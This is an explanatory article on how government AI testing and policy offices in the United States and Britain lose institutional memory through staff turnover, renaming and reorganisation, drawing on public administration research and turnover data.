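# Loss of institutional memory in government AI offices

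## What is institutional memory, and which government AI offices does this concern?

Institutional memory is the knowledge of past work that an organisation can still find and use. It matters a good deal to a group of small government offices that test, monitor and advise on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and Britain opened the two best known in November 2023 and have since renamed both. Several American AI offices have also lost leaders, staff or their old place in government. Each such change raises the practical question of how much the office still knows about its past work.

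An office can lose some of what it knows when a single person leaves. If an office wants to find out whether a new AI model could help someone break into a company's network, its staff run a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold up. A model given the task in plain words may fail at something it could do with better handling. The staff therefore rewrite the prompts, connect the model to a command line or the internet, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or set several copies to criticise each other's work. Evaluators call this elicitation. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing office, published in July 2025, elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power, so an unskilled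 tester could judge a dangerous model to be harmless.

If the best tester resigns, the final report remains, with its scores and perhaps the prompts that produced them. It is unlikely to list everything the tester tried and dropped, or the small signs in a transcript that suggested the model could do better. The old prompts are also of limited use because, as the institute concedes, current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so the successor needs the skill to find new ones. The successor must also judge when to stop. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there is always some further way to improve a model's score, and so no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough.

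A team at the British institute spent two months trying to write the skill down. Its checklist covers baselines, pilot studies, shared reporting formats and the recording of failures as well as successes. For the "more intuitive or creative aspects", the team relied on "evolving norms" among its researchers and set up a working group to maintain them. The institute said it did this to make its experiments consistent. It did not mention a resignation, so the case illustrates how a loss could happen but does not document one.

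### What holds an office's memory

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to write down fully, such as the part of the tester's skill that was not on the checklist. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) describes it among ordinary public administrators, who learn judgement and diplomacy by doing the job and watching others do it. There is no obvious reason why technical staff should be different.

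People are the first carrier of an office's memory. Besides their skills, they know the reasons for past decisions, such as why the office abandoned a test or distrusts a certain benchmark. Stark calls this the "why" rationale and counts it among the things agencies lose when staff come and go.

Records are the second carrier. In an AI office they include computer code, test questions and transcripts of model behaviour, along with reports and emails. Routines also carry memory. These are work habits that continue as staff change, such as running a pilot before a full experiment. If the reason for a routine is forgotten, staff may follow it without knowing its purpose, or drop it without knowing what it prevented.

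Working relationships are the fourth carrier, and the offices that test AI models depend on them unusually heavily. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) explains that the American institute's authority rests on voluntary cooperation rather than law. The institute therefore sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The British institute has no regulatory power either. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that hiring staff from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the British institute build trust with companies. That trust has practical value. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Signed agreements preserve some of this goodwill when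 staff leave, but the part that depends on one person knowing whom to call at a company is much easier to lose.

Stark divides institutional memory differently, into four categories. He groups files, rules and procedures as formal "storage bins" and treats the stories that staff tell about their organisation as a separate store. He also counts knowledge held outside government, in companies, universities and charities. The fourth category is political, and covers how politicians promote one version of the past and play down others. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement on the American institute is a mild example. Its title, still listed on the department's *Super Intelligence* page, includes a promise to turn the old institute into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre.

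Institutional amnesia is an organisation's loss of knowledge it once had, or its inability to recall or use it. For example, an office may have a file that nobody can find, or a test program that none of its remaining staff can run. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026) compared the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and concluded that they cannot always recall or use knowledge of the past. Amnesia can be deliberate, and it can do good by freeing an office to try a better method. Stark also argues that nobody can quantify memory. If he is right, counts of resignations and budget cuts, which are most of what the public sees, are only indirect evidence of what an office has forgotten.

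### The offices

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name describes the office's job as making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

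Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work on a larger scale. Britain founded it to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding. The same article puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million for 2026. The British figure apparently covers more than one year, so the funding gap is somewhat narrower than these figures suggest, but still wide.

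The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and technology. It drafts and coordinates policy but does not run a testing laboratory. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump gave his science adviser, the official who usually heads OSTP, 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". The institutional memory OSTP can lose is therefore mostly the reasoning behind policies and the contacts who carried them through other departments.

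The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides AI tools to the armed forces. In November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office. Several civilian agencies in Washington also have AI teams, which have gone through similar upheavals.

### Five events that are easy to confuse

An office can change its name, remit or reporting line, or lose staff or funding. Any of these changes can happen without the others, and they affect different carriers of institutional memory, though news reports often treat them as one event.

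Renaming an office does not remove its staff or change its routines. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the same day. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon renamed the CDAO six weeks later, it promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

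But a new name tends to bring a new website, which may omit information recorded on the old one. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the Pentagon office's redesigned site listed only two officials, where earlier versions had named more. Spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control. Vincent reports no damage to internal files, but outsiders lost a way to find out whom to call, which does slight harm to working relationships. An anonymous source also told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior roles were empty. If so, the office lost people around the time of the renaming, though not necessarily because of it.

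A change of remit alters what the office is supposed to work on, and this affects its routines first. Staff stop running the tests that no longer count, the people who know those tests go idle or move to something else, and the old records go unread. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a remit has really changed. In June 2025, when the American institute dropped the word "safety", FedScoop judged that its primary role was more or less the same, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had already described a draft press release that kept most of its responsibilities. The Next Web called the renaming more than cosmetic, because it signalled a preference for lighter rules. Both readings can be true, since a government may change its policy on regulation while the testing continues. After the change to CAISSI, the opening duties on NIST's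 current page nearly match those that SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed for CAISI in 2025. In Britain the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on risks with security implications, which suggests that the institute already had this focus before it was renamed.

A change of reporting line places the office under a different official or department. Staff and files may move across intact, but the new superiors may have different rules for approving publications and may not know what the office can do for them, so the change damages relationships and some routines. UK AISI tells job applicants that it has "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and a move within government could cut those lines even if nobody resigned. Reorganisation here includes changes of remit, changes of reporting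 line and moves to another part of government, but not a change of name alone.

When staff leave, an office loses their knowledge and the relationships they maintained. How prominent they were is a poor guide to how much is lost. CAISI's director Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and his predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted four days. Short tenures like these disrupt decisions and unsettle partners, but someone who was director for four days cannot have taken much of what the office had learned. A tester who had been there since the start might have taken a great deal, even if the departure got no press coverage.

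Loss of funding works more slowly, as the office stops hiring, lets contracts lapse and later loses people. It can also leave staff in place but unable to use what they know. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability. An office that could no longer pay for enough computing might understand this and still publish scores that were too low.

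Some direct evidence shows that institutes can keep working together after their names change. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share research, and that December they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. By July 2026 both had new names, and they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Who works in these offices, and on what terms

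How long people stay, and who can remove them, depends partly on their contracts. A political appointee is an official chosen by the government of the day, who normally leaves when it does. A career official is a civil servant whose job should continue when the government changes, and who normally preserves an office's memory after an election.

Probationary employees in the US federal service are those in the first year or two of a post, and they have weaker protection against dismissal than longer-serving colleagues. New offices are especially exposed because nobody they recruited from outside has served long. An institute that opened in November 2023 and hired through 2024 could easily have had many of its specialists on probation when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, however eminent they were in their field.

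Other staff join for a limited time. Fixed-term employees have contracts for a set period, and people on loan or secondment keep a job with another body and expect to return to it. In 2024 the British office, then still the AI Safety Institute, advertised a post as a temporary appointment, loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months. In another advertisement, on Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* page, it asked for recruits who could stay at least 24 months. A later notice, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, allowed civil servants from other departments to join on loan if their home department agreed the terms beforehand, including their grade on return.

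Young technical offices rely on these arrangements largely because the people they need can earn far more elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists a top salary of £145,000, of which only £74,605 is base pay and the rest is a technical allowance. News Times reports that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty", a phrase that implies an end date. A researcher may accept lower pay for two years but not for twenty, and a university may lend a professor it would not want to lose permanently.

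The American institute's first leadership team included people from inside and outside government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI and founded a non-profit research group, to design and conduct tests of AI models. Rob Reich came on leave from a professorship at Stanford. Mark Latonero had been deputy director of OSTP's national AI office, and Mara Quintero Campbell came from another part of the Commerce Department. They brought knowledge and contacts that a new office could not have developed on its own in its first year.

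When people like these go back to a university or a company, they take what they learned in government with them. Stark's point about knowledge held outside government applies to them, so the office suffers amnesia only if it can no longer reach them. A former tester who is still willing to answer questions can help the office, at least for as long as someone there knows to call.

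## How does an office forget?

Allott (2025) describes how a former colleague helped British officials continue a health policy team's work in 2011. Kathy Melling had spent more than two years at the Department of Health in a team of people on secondment or fixed-term contracts. The new coalition government disbanded the team to save money and left the work to a smaller group of civil servants, but nobody arranged a formal handover. Melling spent her last weeks archiving the team's material and, late on the final evening, sent her personal email address to colleagues across the civil service. Within weeks, officials were writing to ask for help. They knew almost nothing about the policy, could not find the digital archive and appeared to be doing the work again from scratch. Melling visited them several times in her own time, and believes that without her email the department would have lost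 everything the team had done.

That is one person's account, given more than a decade later, but it shows how an office can forget something while the files still exist. Much of the academic debate about such cases goes back to *Institutional Amnesia* (Pollitt, 2000), which blamed unwillingness to consult the past as well as inability to do so. Staff may never make a record, or they may make one and lose it. They may keep it where nobody can reach it quickly, as happened to Melling's archive, or they may have it within easy reach and not think to look.

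People often fail to make a record for innocent reasons. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) quotes someone from a British industry body who saw no need to write down the lessons of a cancelled housing policy because "it's kind of all fresh in our brains". Officials can also leave things unrecorded to protect themselves. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Allott that freedom-of-information requests and public inquiries make officials less candid on paper. Existing records can be lost when a database overwrites old entries or when the software that opens them goes out of use. In an AI office, a saved test may also become unusable because it needs a model that its developer has withdrawn.

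An office can forget what is in its own records when staff don't read them. After writing a plan on family violence, Tasmanian officials realised that they had not opened a checklist left for them by an earlier task force on bushfires. A senior European official told Pollitt that the Commission had plenty of archived evaluations, but staff had no time to read them and some did not know they existed.

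### Why offices forget

Pollitt's article blamed four developments. Frequent restructuring creates new bodies that soon lose touch with the records and staff of their predecessors. Record-keeping moves from paper to computers and then from one program to another, and something is lost each time. Fewer people spend their whole career in public service. Finally, it has become fashionable in management to treat the past as irrelevant. Pollitt's later work shifted the emphasis slightly. *Is institutional memory in decline?* (Cosstick, 2021) reports the later list of causes as high turnover, changing IT systems, restructuring, and careers that reward management skill over the ability to hold and recall knowledge.

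OFTEL, then the British telecommunications regulator, is the closest example in Pollitt's article to a small technical office. It had high turnover for a government body and did much of its business in meetings, with poor notes. It was also moving from paper to electronic files without a systematic plan, and staff filed emails haphazardly. At times its outside consultants were its best substitute for institutional memory.

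Pollitt took the OFTEL case from other scholars and added vignettes from interviews. He also checked the indexes of ten public management textbooks and found 137 entries on change, innovation and learning, but only one on memory, precedent or anything similar. This is good evidence that researchers had neglected the subject, but it cannot show how common amnesia is. Pollitt conceded that nobody had done the research needed to estimate its frequency.

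Stark (2019) examined more systematically why some agencies forget more than others in *Explaining institutional amnesia in government*. He chose four public inquiries into disasters: the 2007 floods in England, the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires in Australia, the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the SARS outbreak in Ontario, Canada. An inquiry leaves a dated list of lessons, so a researcher can check years later what became of them. According to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), Stark combined the cases with 100 interviews with ministers, policy officials and other public sector leaders. He arrived at four explanations: organisational churn, weak absorptive capacity, strategic forgetting, and the fading of historical storytelling.

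*Institutional amnesia and public policy*, by Stark and Head, also reports on 100 interviews with senior practitioners in the same four countries, apparently the same set. They found that public sector leaders widely regarded amnesia as a serious concern. The article offers its claims about how amnesia harms policy as hypotheses for others to test. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced officials worry about and what they blame, but weaker evidence of how much their agencies had forgotten. People whose work involved a disaster inquiry may also think about forgotten lessons more than most officials do.

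### Four mechanisms in one small office

A made-up case shows how each of Stark's explanations would work in an AI testing office. Suppose an institute tests models for dangerous biological knowledge with 200 questions, and a tester finds that 50 of them have leaked onto the internet. Models have probably seen the answers in training, so a high score on those 50 is poor evidence of what a model can work out for itself. The tester tells two colleagues and posts a note in a chat thread.

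Churn is the repeated movement of staff, leaders or functions into, out of and around an office, and Stark's interviewees mentioned it more than any other cause. Within eighteen months, all three testers who know about the leak take other jobs. The chat thread still exists, but nobody has a reason to search it. The testers' successors run all 200 questions, get a high score and report that a new model is more dangerous than it is. A restructuring could have the same effect even if nobody resigned, by moving the three testers to another team and leaving the question set behind.

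Absorptive capacity is an office's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge offered to it, including its own old records. ANZSOG's summary is mostly about whether an agency can build a lesson into its existing systems before the lesson is lost. Floods, bushfires and earthquakes all raised lessons about planning and building, but the planning rules were so complex that agencies did not properly absorb all of those lessons.

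Even if the tester writes a clear memo before leaving, somebody still has to understand it, remove the 50 questions from the test code, and recalculate earlier scores so they remain comparable with new ones. If nobody has the time or statistical skills, the office files the memo and carries on as before. Once someone has changed the code, the office can keep applying the lesson after everyone who remembers it has left. Outside pressure can help get this done. The Australian bushfire inquiry had an independent monitor who kept checking that agencies followed through on their commitments.

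Strategic forgetting takes two forms in the interviews. Elections, media pressure and shifts in public attention leave elected politicians little chance to remember anything for long. Leaders may also encourage forgetting because it suits them. A British hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt in 1995 that she had removed all but one of the existing service directors within 18 months. In the testing institute, a new director who wants to signal a fresh start might tell staff to stop citing reports from the previous leadership. The memo about the leak would stay on file, but a junior employee who brought it up would seem to be defending the old leadership. Melling recalled that colleagues disliked her team of specialists as "know-it-alls".

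This motive is hard to prove from outside, because a director who drops an old test may simply think it was a bad test.

Storytelling preserves the reason for a practice. Interviewees repeatedly said it was important to have people who knew the story of a crisis and passed it on. Suppose the institute once raised a false alarm because of the leaked questions, and older staff tell newcomers about it. As long as they do, everyone understands why the office leaves out 50 questions. Once they leave, the rule looks like an arbitrary waste of a quarter of the test, and someone who wants a larger sample puts the questions back.

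Stark also found that agencies forget at different speeds. Central agencies, which work closest to political leaders, attract ambitious officials who soon move on. Departments with a single policy field forget more slowly, partly because interest groups keep reminding them of the past. Expert agencies remember best, because their specialists stay to develop their expertise and treat preserving knowledge as part of the job. Turnover data give some support to the claim about central agencies. Futurum Careers' *How and why do governments forget?* (2023), an interview with Stark and two colleagues, reports that turnover in Australia, New Zealand and Britain was highest around the prime minister and lowest in the foreign affairs department.

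On this pattern, OSTP, which works inside the White House, should lose institutional memory quickly, and the testing institutes should keep it well. The prediction for the institutes is doubtful because some of their specialists do not plan to stay and because the institutes are young. *Institutional memory in the civil service* (Sausman, 2023) reports a talk in which Heather Lovell, one of Stark's co-researchers, said that mature organisations tend to be better at learning lessons from past work.

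### Files or stories?

Corbett and colleagues see institutional memory as "dynamic", consisting of stories that people retell and revise across many departments, companies and outside bodies. They think the debate has wrongly treated it as "static", a single record in a department's files. A file affects a decision only when somebody reads it and connects it with the problem at hand. The group later expanded the argument into a book, *Institutional Memory as Storytelling*.

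Their evidence comes from 40 interviews about four policies: zero-carbon homes in Britain, electricity smart meters in the Australian state of Victoria, a family violence plan in Tasmania, and cooperation between justice agencies in New Zealand. The New Zealand agencies came closest to the static ideal. A former military man ran things, and one official said "everything was written down", but newcomers still learned much of the job by watching others. A manager there thought a good process could outlive the people who ran it "so long as everybody doesn't change at once".

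The British case shows that memory can survive outside government. When ministers abandoned the zero-carbon policy in 2015, the Zero Carbon Hub, which industry and government had funded together, closed. Money was available to keep its publications online, and its former director started a company that had the same operational, technical and project directors and carried on much of the work.

Outside memory was more awkward in Victoria, where the state relied on the electricity companies' knowledge when it introduced smart meters. A consumer advocate complained that in energy policy "the industry has all the expertise". AI testing institutes face a similar danger. Developers keep records of their own safety tests, so an institute that forgets what it found last year may have to ask the company it is supposed to check.

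Corbett and colleagues disagree with Pollitt less than it first appears. Pollitt had already listed the experience of current staff and an organisation's norms, alongside its files and routines, as places where memory resides, and Corbett and colleagues agree that documents are necessary but think they are not sufficient. Cosstick reports a sharper objection from Dennis Grube, one of the group. If turnover and restructuring are the problem, the ideal solution would be to return to a time before them, and Grube doubts that such a time existed. The Fulton Report criticised high turnover in the British civil service as early as 1968. But Pollitt claimed only that several trends had made forgetting more likely, not that it was new, and he did not want to bring back the old central registry.

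Melling's case supports both sides. The archive was useless until a person could point to it, as Corbett and colleagues would expect, but there would have been little to point to if she had not spent her last weeks building it. Written records probably matter more for technical work than for general policy advice. Colleagues can explain from memory why the biology test once raised a false alarm, but they cannot recite which 50 of the 200 questions leaked. Stories can also be wrong, and an office without files has little to check them against. Corbett and colleagues cite the dossier on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a reminder that a narrative can mislead a government.

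The two groups of researchers have since worked together. The 2026 book by Stark and colleagues, whose team includes Corbett, Grube and Lovell, covers formal and cultural amnesia in separate parts, with case studies of aid agencies, the British Treasury and the reorganisation of energy departments. In an earlier Australian government notice, *Research Project on ‘Institutional Amnesia’ in the Public Service*, APS Reform asked public servants to complete the team's survey, saying that there were no data linking memory to performance.

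In *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, Stark and colleagues report a survey with 1,608 responses, followed by 75 interviews to explain the answers. They found that amnesia led agencies to recycle old ideas and practices, and that staff wasted effort relearning how to find information. Amnesia also sometimes created better conditions for tackling an old problem. This evidence is much broader than the 100 earlier interviews, but it still relies on public servants' accounts of their own workplaces. Neither project covered the United States, where a new president replaces far more senior officials than a new British prime minister does.

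### How a new name hides old records

None of these studies measured how renaming an office affects the ability to find records. The likely steps are easy to work out, though, and they lead to the situation Melling's successors started in.

The first problem is search terms. The American institute has had three names in three years, and the last two abbreviations, CAISI and CAISSI, differ by one letter. Suppose the memo about the leaked questions dates from 2024. Someone who joins in late 2026 and searches the shared drive for "CAISSI" will not find it, because its author called the office the AI Safety Institute. Searching for the old abbreviation, AISI, may also bring up the British institute's papers. The switch to "super intelligence" makes searching harder still, because the word for the subject has changed too. A newcomer has to guess the terms that a colleague who was there in 2024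 would know.

Removing a web page also makes records harder to find, because links to it in reports, emails and other agencies' documents stop working. This affects staff as well as outsiders, because an office's public site is often the most convenient index of what it has published. The documents may be safe in an archive, but to request one, a person must know that it exists and roughly what its title was.

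Even when staff find a record, they may not be able to use it. Pollitt noted that electronic documents easily lose the information about who made them, when and why, which readers need to judge whether to trust them. A newcomer who finds a test report from an office that no longer seems to exist may not know whether it is a draft, whether a later version replaced it, or whether it came from the same organisation. Repeating the test may look safer. After a few experiences like this, people stop searching and no longer think of using records that are hard to find.

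How much harm renaming an office does depends heavily on who is still there. If the office redirects its old web addresses and most of the staff remain, anyone confused by the new name can ask a colleague and sort it out in a few minutes. Renaming does real damage when the people who remember the old name leave at about the same time as the change.

### How fast a skill can disappear

Suppose that 30% of an office's staff leave each year and that everyone is equally likely to go. Of the original team, 70% would remain after one year, 49% after two, and about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) after three. A team of 20 would then have about seven of its original members.

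The 30% is an assumption, not a measurement of any AI office. It is well within the range across British civil service departments, where between 10% and 45% of senior officials left their departments in 2016–17, according to Institute for Government figures that Cosstick cites. At 10% a year, 73% of the original team would remain after three years, compared with 17% at 45% a year.

An office's memory depends on how many people have each skill. If only one tester knows how to do something, the office has a 30% chance of losing the skill in a given year. If two people know it and decide independently whether to leave, the chance of losing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With three people it is 2.7%. The table extends the calculation to three years. One column assumes that nobody teaches the skill to anyone else, and the other assumes that the office restores the original number of skilled people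 at the end of each year if at least one is left to teach.

| People with the skill at the start | Chance of losing it in one year | Within three years, no teaching | Within three years, with teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 28% | 8% |

These figures hold only if people leave independently of one another. Suppose instead that each year there is a 30% chance of an event, such as a mass dismissal, that removes the whole team. The chance of losing the skill is then 30% whether one person has it or ten. A mix of the two is more realistic. If there is a 5% yearly chance of a mass dismissal, and each person otherwise has an independent 30% chance of leaving, an office with three skilled people has a 7.6% chance of losing the skill in a year. Adding more skilled people brings the risk closer to 5% but never below it.

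The researchers in the Futurum Careers interview similarly expected that staff who leave gradually can pass stories on, but that if a whole team leaves together, nobody remains to teach the next one. They had not yet tested this. Departures can also cluster without a mass dismissal. Three specialists who join in the same month on two-year contracts may all leave in the same month, and a company that recruits one tester may well later recruit that tester's friends.

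The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out some of the ways an office retains knowledge. Written records and routines can preserve part of a skill after everyone who had it has gone. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, proposes that centralised agencies with standardised tasks suffer less disruption when staff leave, because the structure retains some knowledge of the work. Some former employees also still answer their email, as Melling did.

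Other omissions make the table too optimistic. The people with the rarest skills probably get the best outside offers, so they may be much more likely than the average employee to leave in a given year. The last column also treats teaching as quick and certain, but a tacit skill may take months of working side by side to pass on, so the newcomer has to arrive before the expert leaves. A hiring freeze can therefore damage an office's memory even in a year when few people leave, because those who do leave have nobody to teach.

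## What have turnover, reorganisation and closure cost other agencies?

The best measurements of how staff losses harm a government come from agencies that are older, and mostly larger, than the AI offices. Researchers have studied British departments, the US federal workforce, Brazilian schools, and two American research agencies that lost more than half their staff when the government moved them to another city. These studies measure departures, money or output, but not forgotten knowledge directly, so estimating how much of the harm in each case came from forgetting requires some judgement.

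### Turnover

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (January 2019) put the cost of excessive turnover in the British civil service at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. A 2019 summary by Ireland's Institute of Public Administration, also titled *Moving On*, gives the full range as £36 million to £74 million.

The estimated cost is small for an organisation the size of the civil service. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the civil service had 520,440 staff in late 2025, 35% more than at its low point in 2016. It therefore had at least 385,000 staff when the think tank made its estimate, so even the top of the range is less than £200 per official per year.

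The think tank thought the indirect costs were higher, but it gave examples rather than a total. Two policy teams, one for welfare at the Treasury and one for homelessness at the housing ministry, changed almost entirely within three years. *First degree churn* (Sasse, 2019), an article by one of the report's authors, added a farm payments scheme and Universal Credit, which merged several welfare benefits. Both were large projects that kept changing leaders, and together they wasted nearly £200 million, more than twice the annual estimate for the whole civil service.

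Sasse did not show how much of that waste the changes of leader caused. The project's problems could also have caused the changes, since a failing project tends to drive its leaders out. The number of changes is also uncertain. Sasse wrote that Universal Credit had five leaders in one year, but Johnstone (2019), in *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*, quotes him as saying five in three years.

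The report's claim that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average also needed correcting. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the data measured how long the people then in post had been there so far. If every official stayed exactly four years and arrivals were evenly spread, those in post on any given day would have been there for an average of two years. Actual stays could therefore be up to about twice as long as the original wording implied.

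Official turnover figures have another gap, because the government publishes data on people who leave a department but not on those who change jobs inside one. An official who moves from the homelessness team to another job in the same ministry doesn't appear in the figures, although the team has lost that person's knowledge. The Institute for Government reports that total turnover fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25, mainly because fewer people moved between departments. It warns that recruitment freezes may have shifted some of this movement inside departments, where outsiders cannot see it.

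High turnover can also be fairly harmless. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* reports that turnover at the health department rose from 14% to 51% in 2021/22, probably because it was winding down its pandemic work. Most of those jobs no longer needed doing, though officials may want the departed staff's knowledge in the next pandemic.

American personnel records show more precisely who leaves after an election. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, followed about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence agencies from 1988 to 2011. They compared departures in the first year of a new presidency with those in other years, adjusting for other factors that affect whether people leave, including age, education, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

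The clearest effect was among career senior executives, the roughly 7,000 civil servants who work just below the political appointees. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in the first year of a new administration. The difference is about 110 extra departures across the government.

Executives were also more likely to leave when their agency's mission clashed with the president's politics. Bolton and colleagues used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. They defined a mismatch as a liberal agency under a Republican president or a conservative agency under a Democrat. In the third year of a presidency, a mismatch raised an executive's chance of leaving by 1.7 percentage points. The effect faded after that and reversed in some later years.

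The study's most striking number, a 30.9% increase in senior turnover, is the combined effect of all the political factors over three years. The model predicts that 19.75% of executives would leave a well-matched, high-priority agency in three years without a change of president. For a mismatched, low-priority agency, when one of the three years follows a change of president, it predicts 25.85%, or about six more departures per hundred executives.

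Elections had little effect on turnover below the executive level. Officials in the grades just below the executives were slightly more likely to stay in the first year, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, found no political cycles in the civil service in records from 1997 to 2019. An effect confined to a few thousand executives could easily disappear in an average across the whole workforce, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

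Bolton and colleagues' data cover only four changes of president, so something else about those years may have influenced the result. The data also end in 2011 and provide little evidence about mass dismissals. Most importantly, the study measured departures, not performance. Bolton and colleagues reasonably infer that transitions may cause agencies to lose institutional memory, but they did not test this.

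*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) connects turnover to the quality of a service in Brazil. It compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides a very close race, so the two groups should be similar in other respects. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, gives much stronger evidence than simply comparing towns that changed party with towns that did not.

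In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same three economists found that a change of party brought in new staff across several public services, including people well below the top. The share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after such a change. Municipal schools also replaced more of their staff, and their pupils scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in tests, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 47th or 48th. Gallegos (2023) reproduced the main results, with minor computational differences, in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*.

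Scores did not fall at local schools outside the mayor's control, so a local recession or other town-wide change is unlikely to explain the drop. But a new mayor might have changed other things in municipal schools, such as budgets or teaching priorities, that could explain it. The drop in test scores is also a net effect. In slides from 2018, Akhtari and colleagues noted that replacing staff could help by removing entrenched officials and do harm by removing people who knew the organisation. The loss of knowledge did more damage than the drop suggests if the new staff brought some benefits, and less if the mayor hired less capable people.

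### Reorganisation

The widely quoted British estimates of what it costs to create a department come mostly from a model. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) says that direct costs, such as new IT, start at £15 million. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, gives a total of up to £34 million, including lost productivity. The institute's own summary could also mean £34 million on top of the £15 million.

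The cost of reorganisation varies widely between departments. Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs* lists the think tank's estimates as £15 million in the first year for the energy and climate department created in 2008, more than £30 million for the environment department, and almost £175 million for the Department for Work and Pensions. The article notes that these figures exclude any loss of institutional memory.

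The £15 million figure goes back to a cost model that the Institute for Government built in 2010, according to *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, an article by Roberts for the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes. The Institute had little choice but to model the costs because, as it complained at the time, Whitehall kept little information on what reorganisations cost or achieved.

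The productivity estimate depends on a rule of thumb, which Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach* describes as a productivity loss of roughly 20% for a fifth of staff, lasting ten months or more. That is 4% of the department's capacity, or about 3.3% of a year's work if the loss lasts ten months. This is a sensible allowance for disruption such as waiting for new laptops and working out reporting lines, but it does not measure the loss of institutional memory.

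Britain merged its Foreign Office with its international development department in 2020. Civil Service World reports that the National Audit Office put the cost of the merger at £24.7 million or more, and that turnover nearly doubled among Grade 6 staff, the managers just below the senior civil service. The merger may not account for the whole increase, because it happened during the pandemic and staff across government were changing jobs more often by 2021/22.

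The most detailed before-and-after record of a reorganisation comes from the US Department of Agriculture. In September 2019 the department moved most posts at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service (ERS) consists mostly of economists, who study subjects such as food, trade and rural life. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants. Staff had less than four months after the department announced the destination to decide whether to move, and more than half left.

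The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Agency Relocations* (2022). The table uses GAO's counts of permanent full-time staff.

| End of fiscal year (September) | ERS staff | ERS staff with over two years' service | NIFA staff | NIFA staff with over two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
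| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

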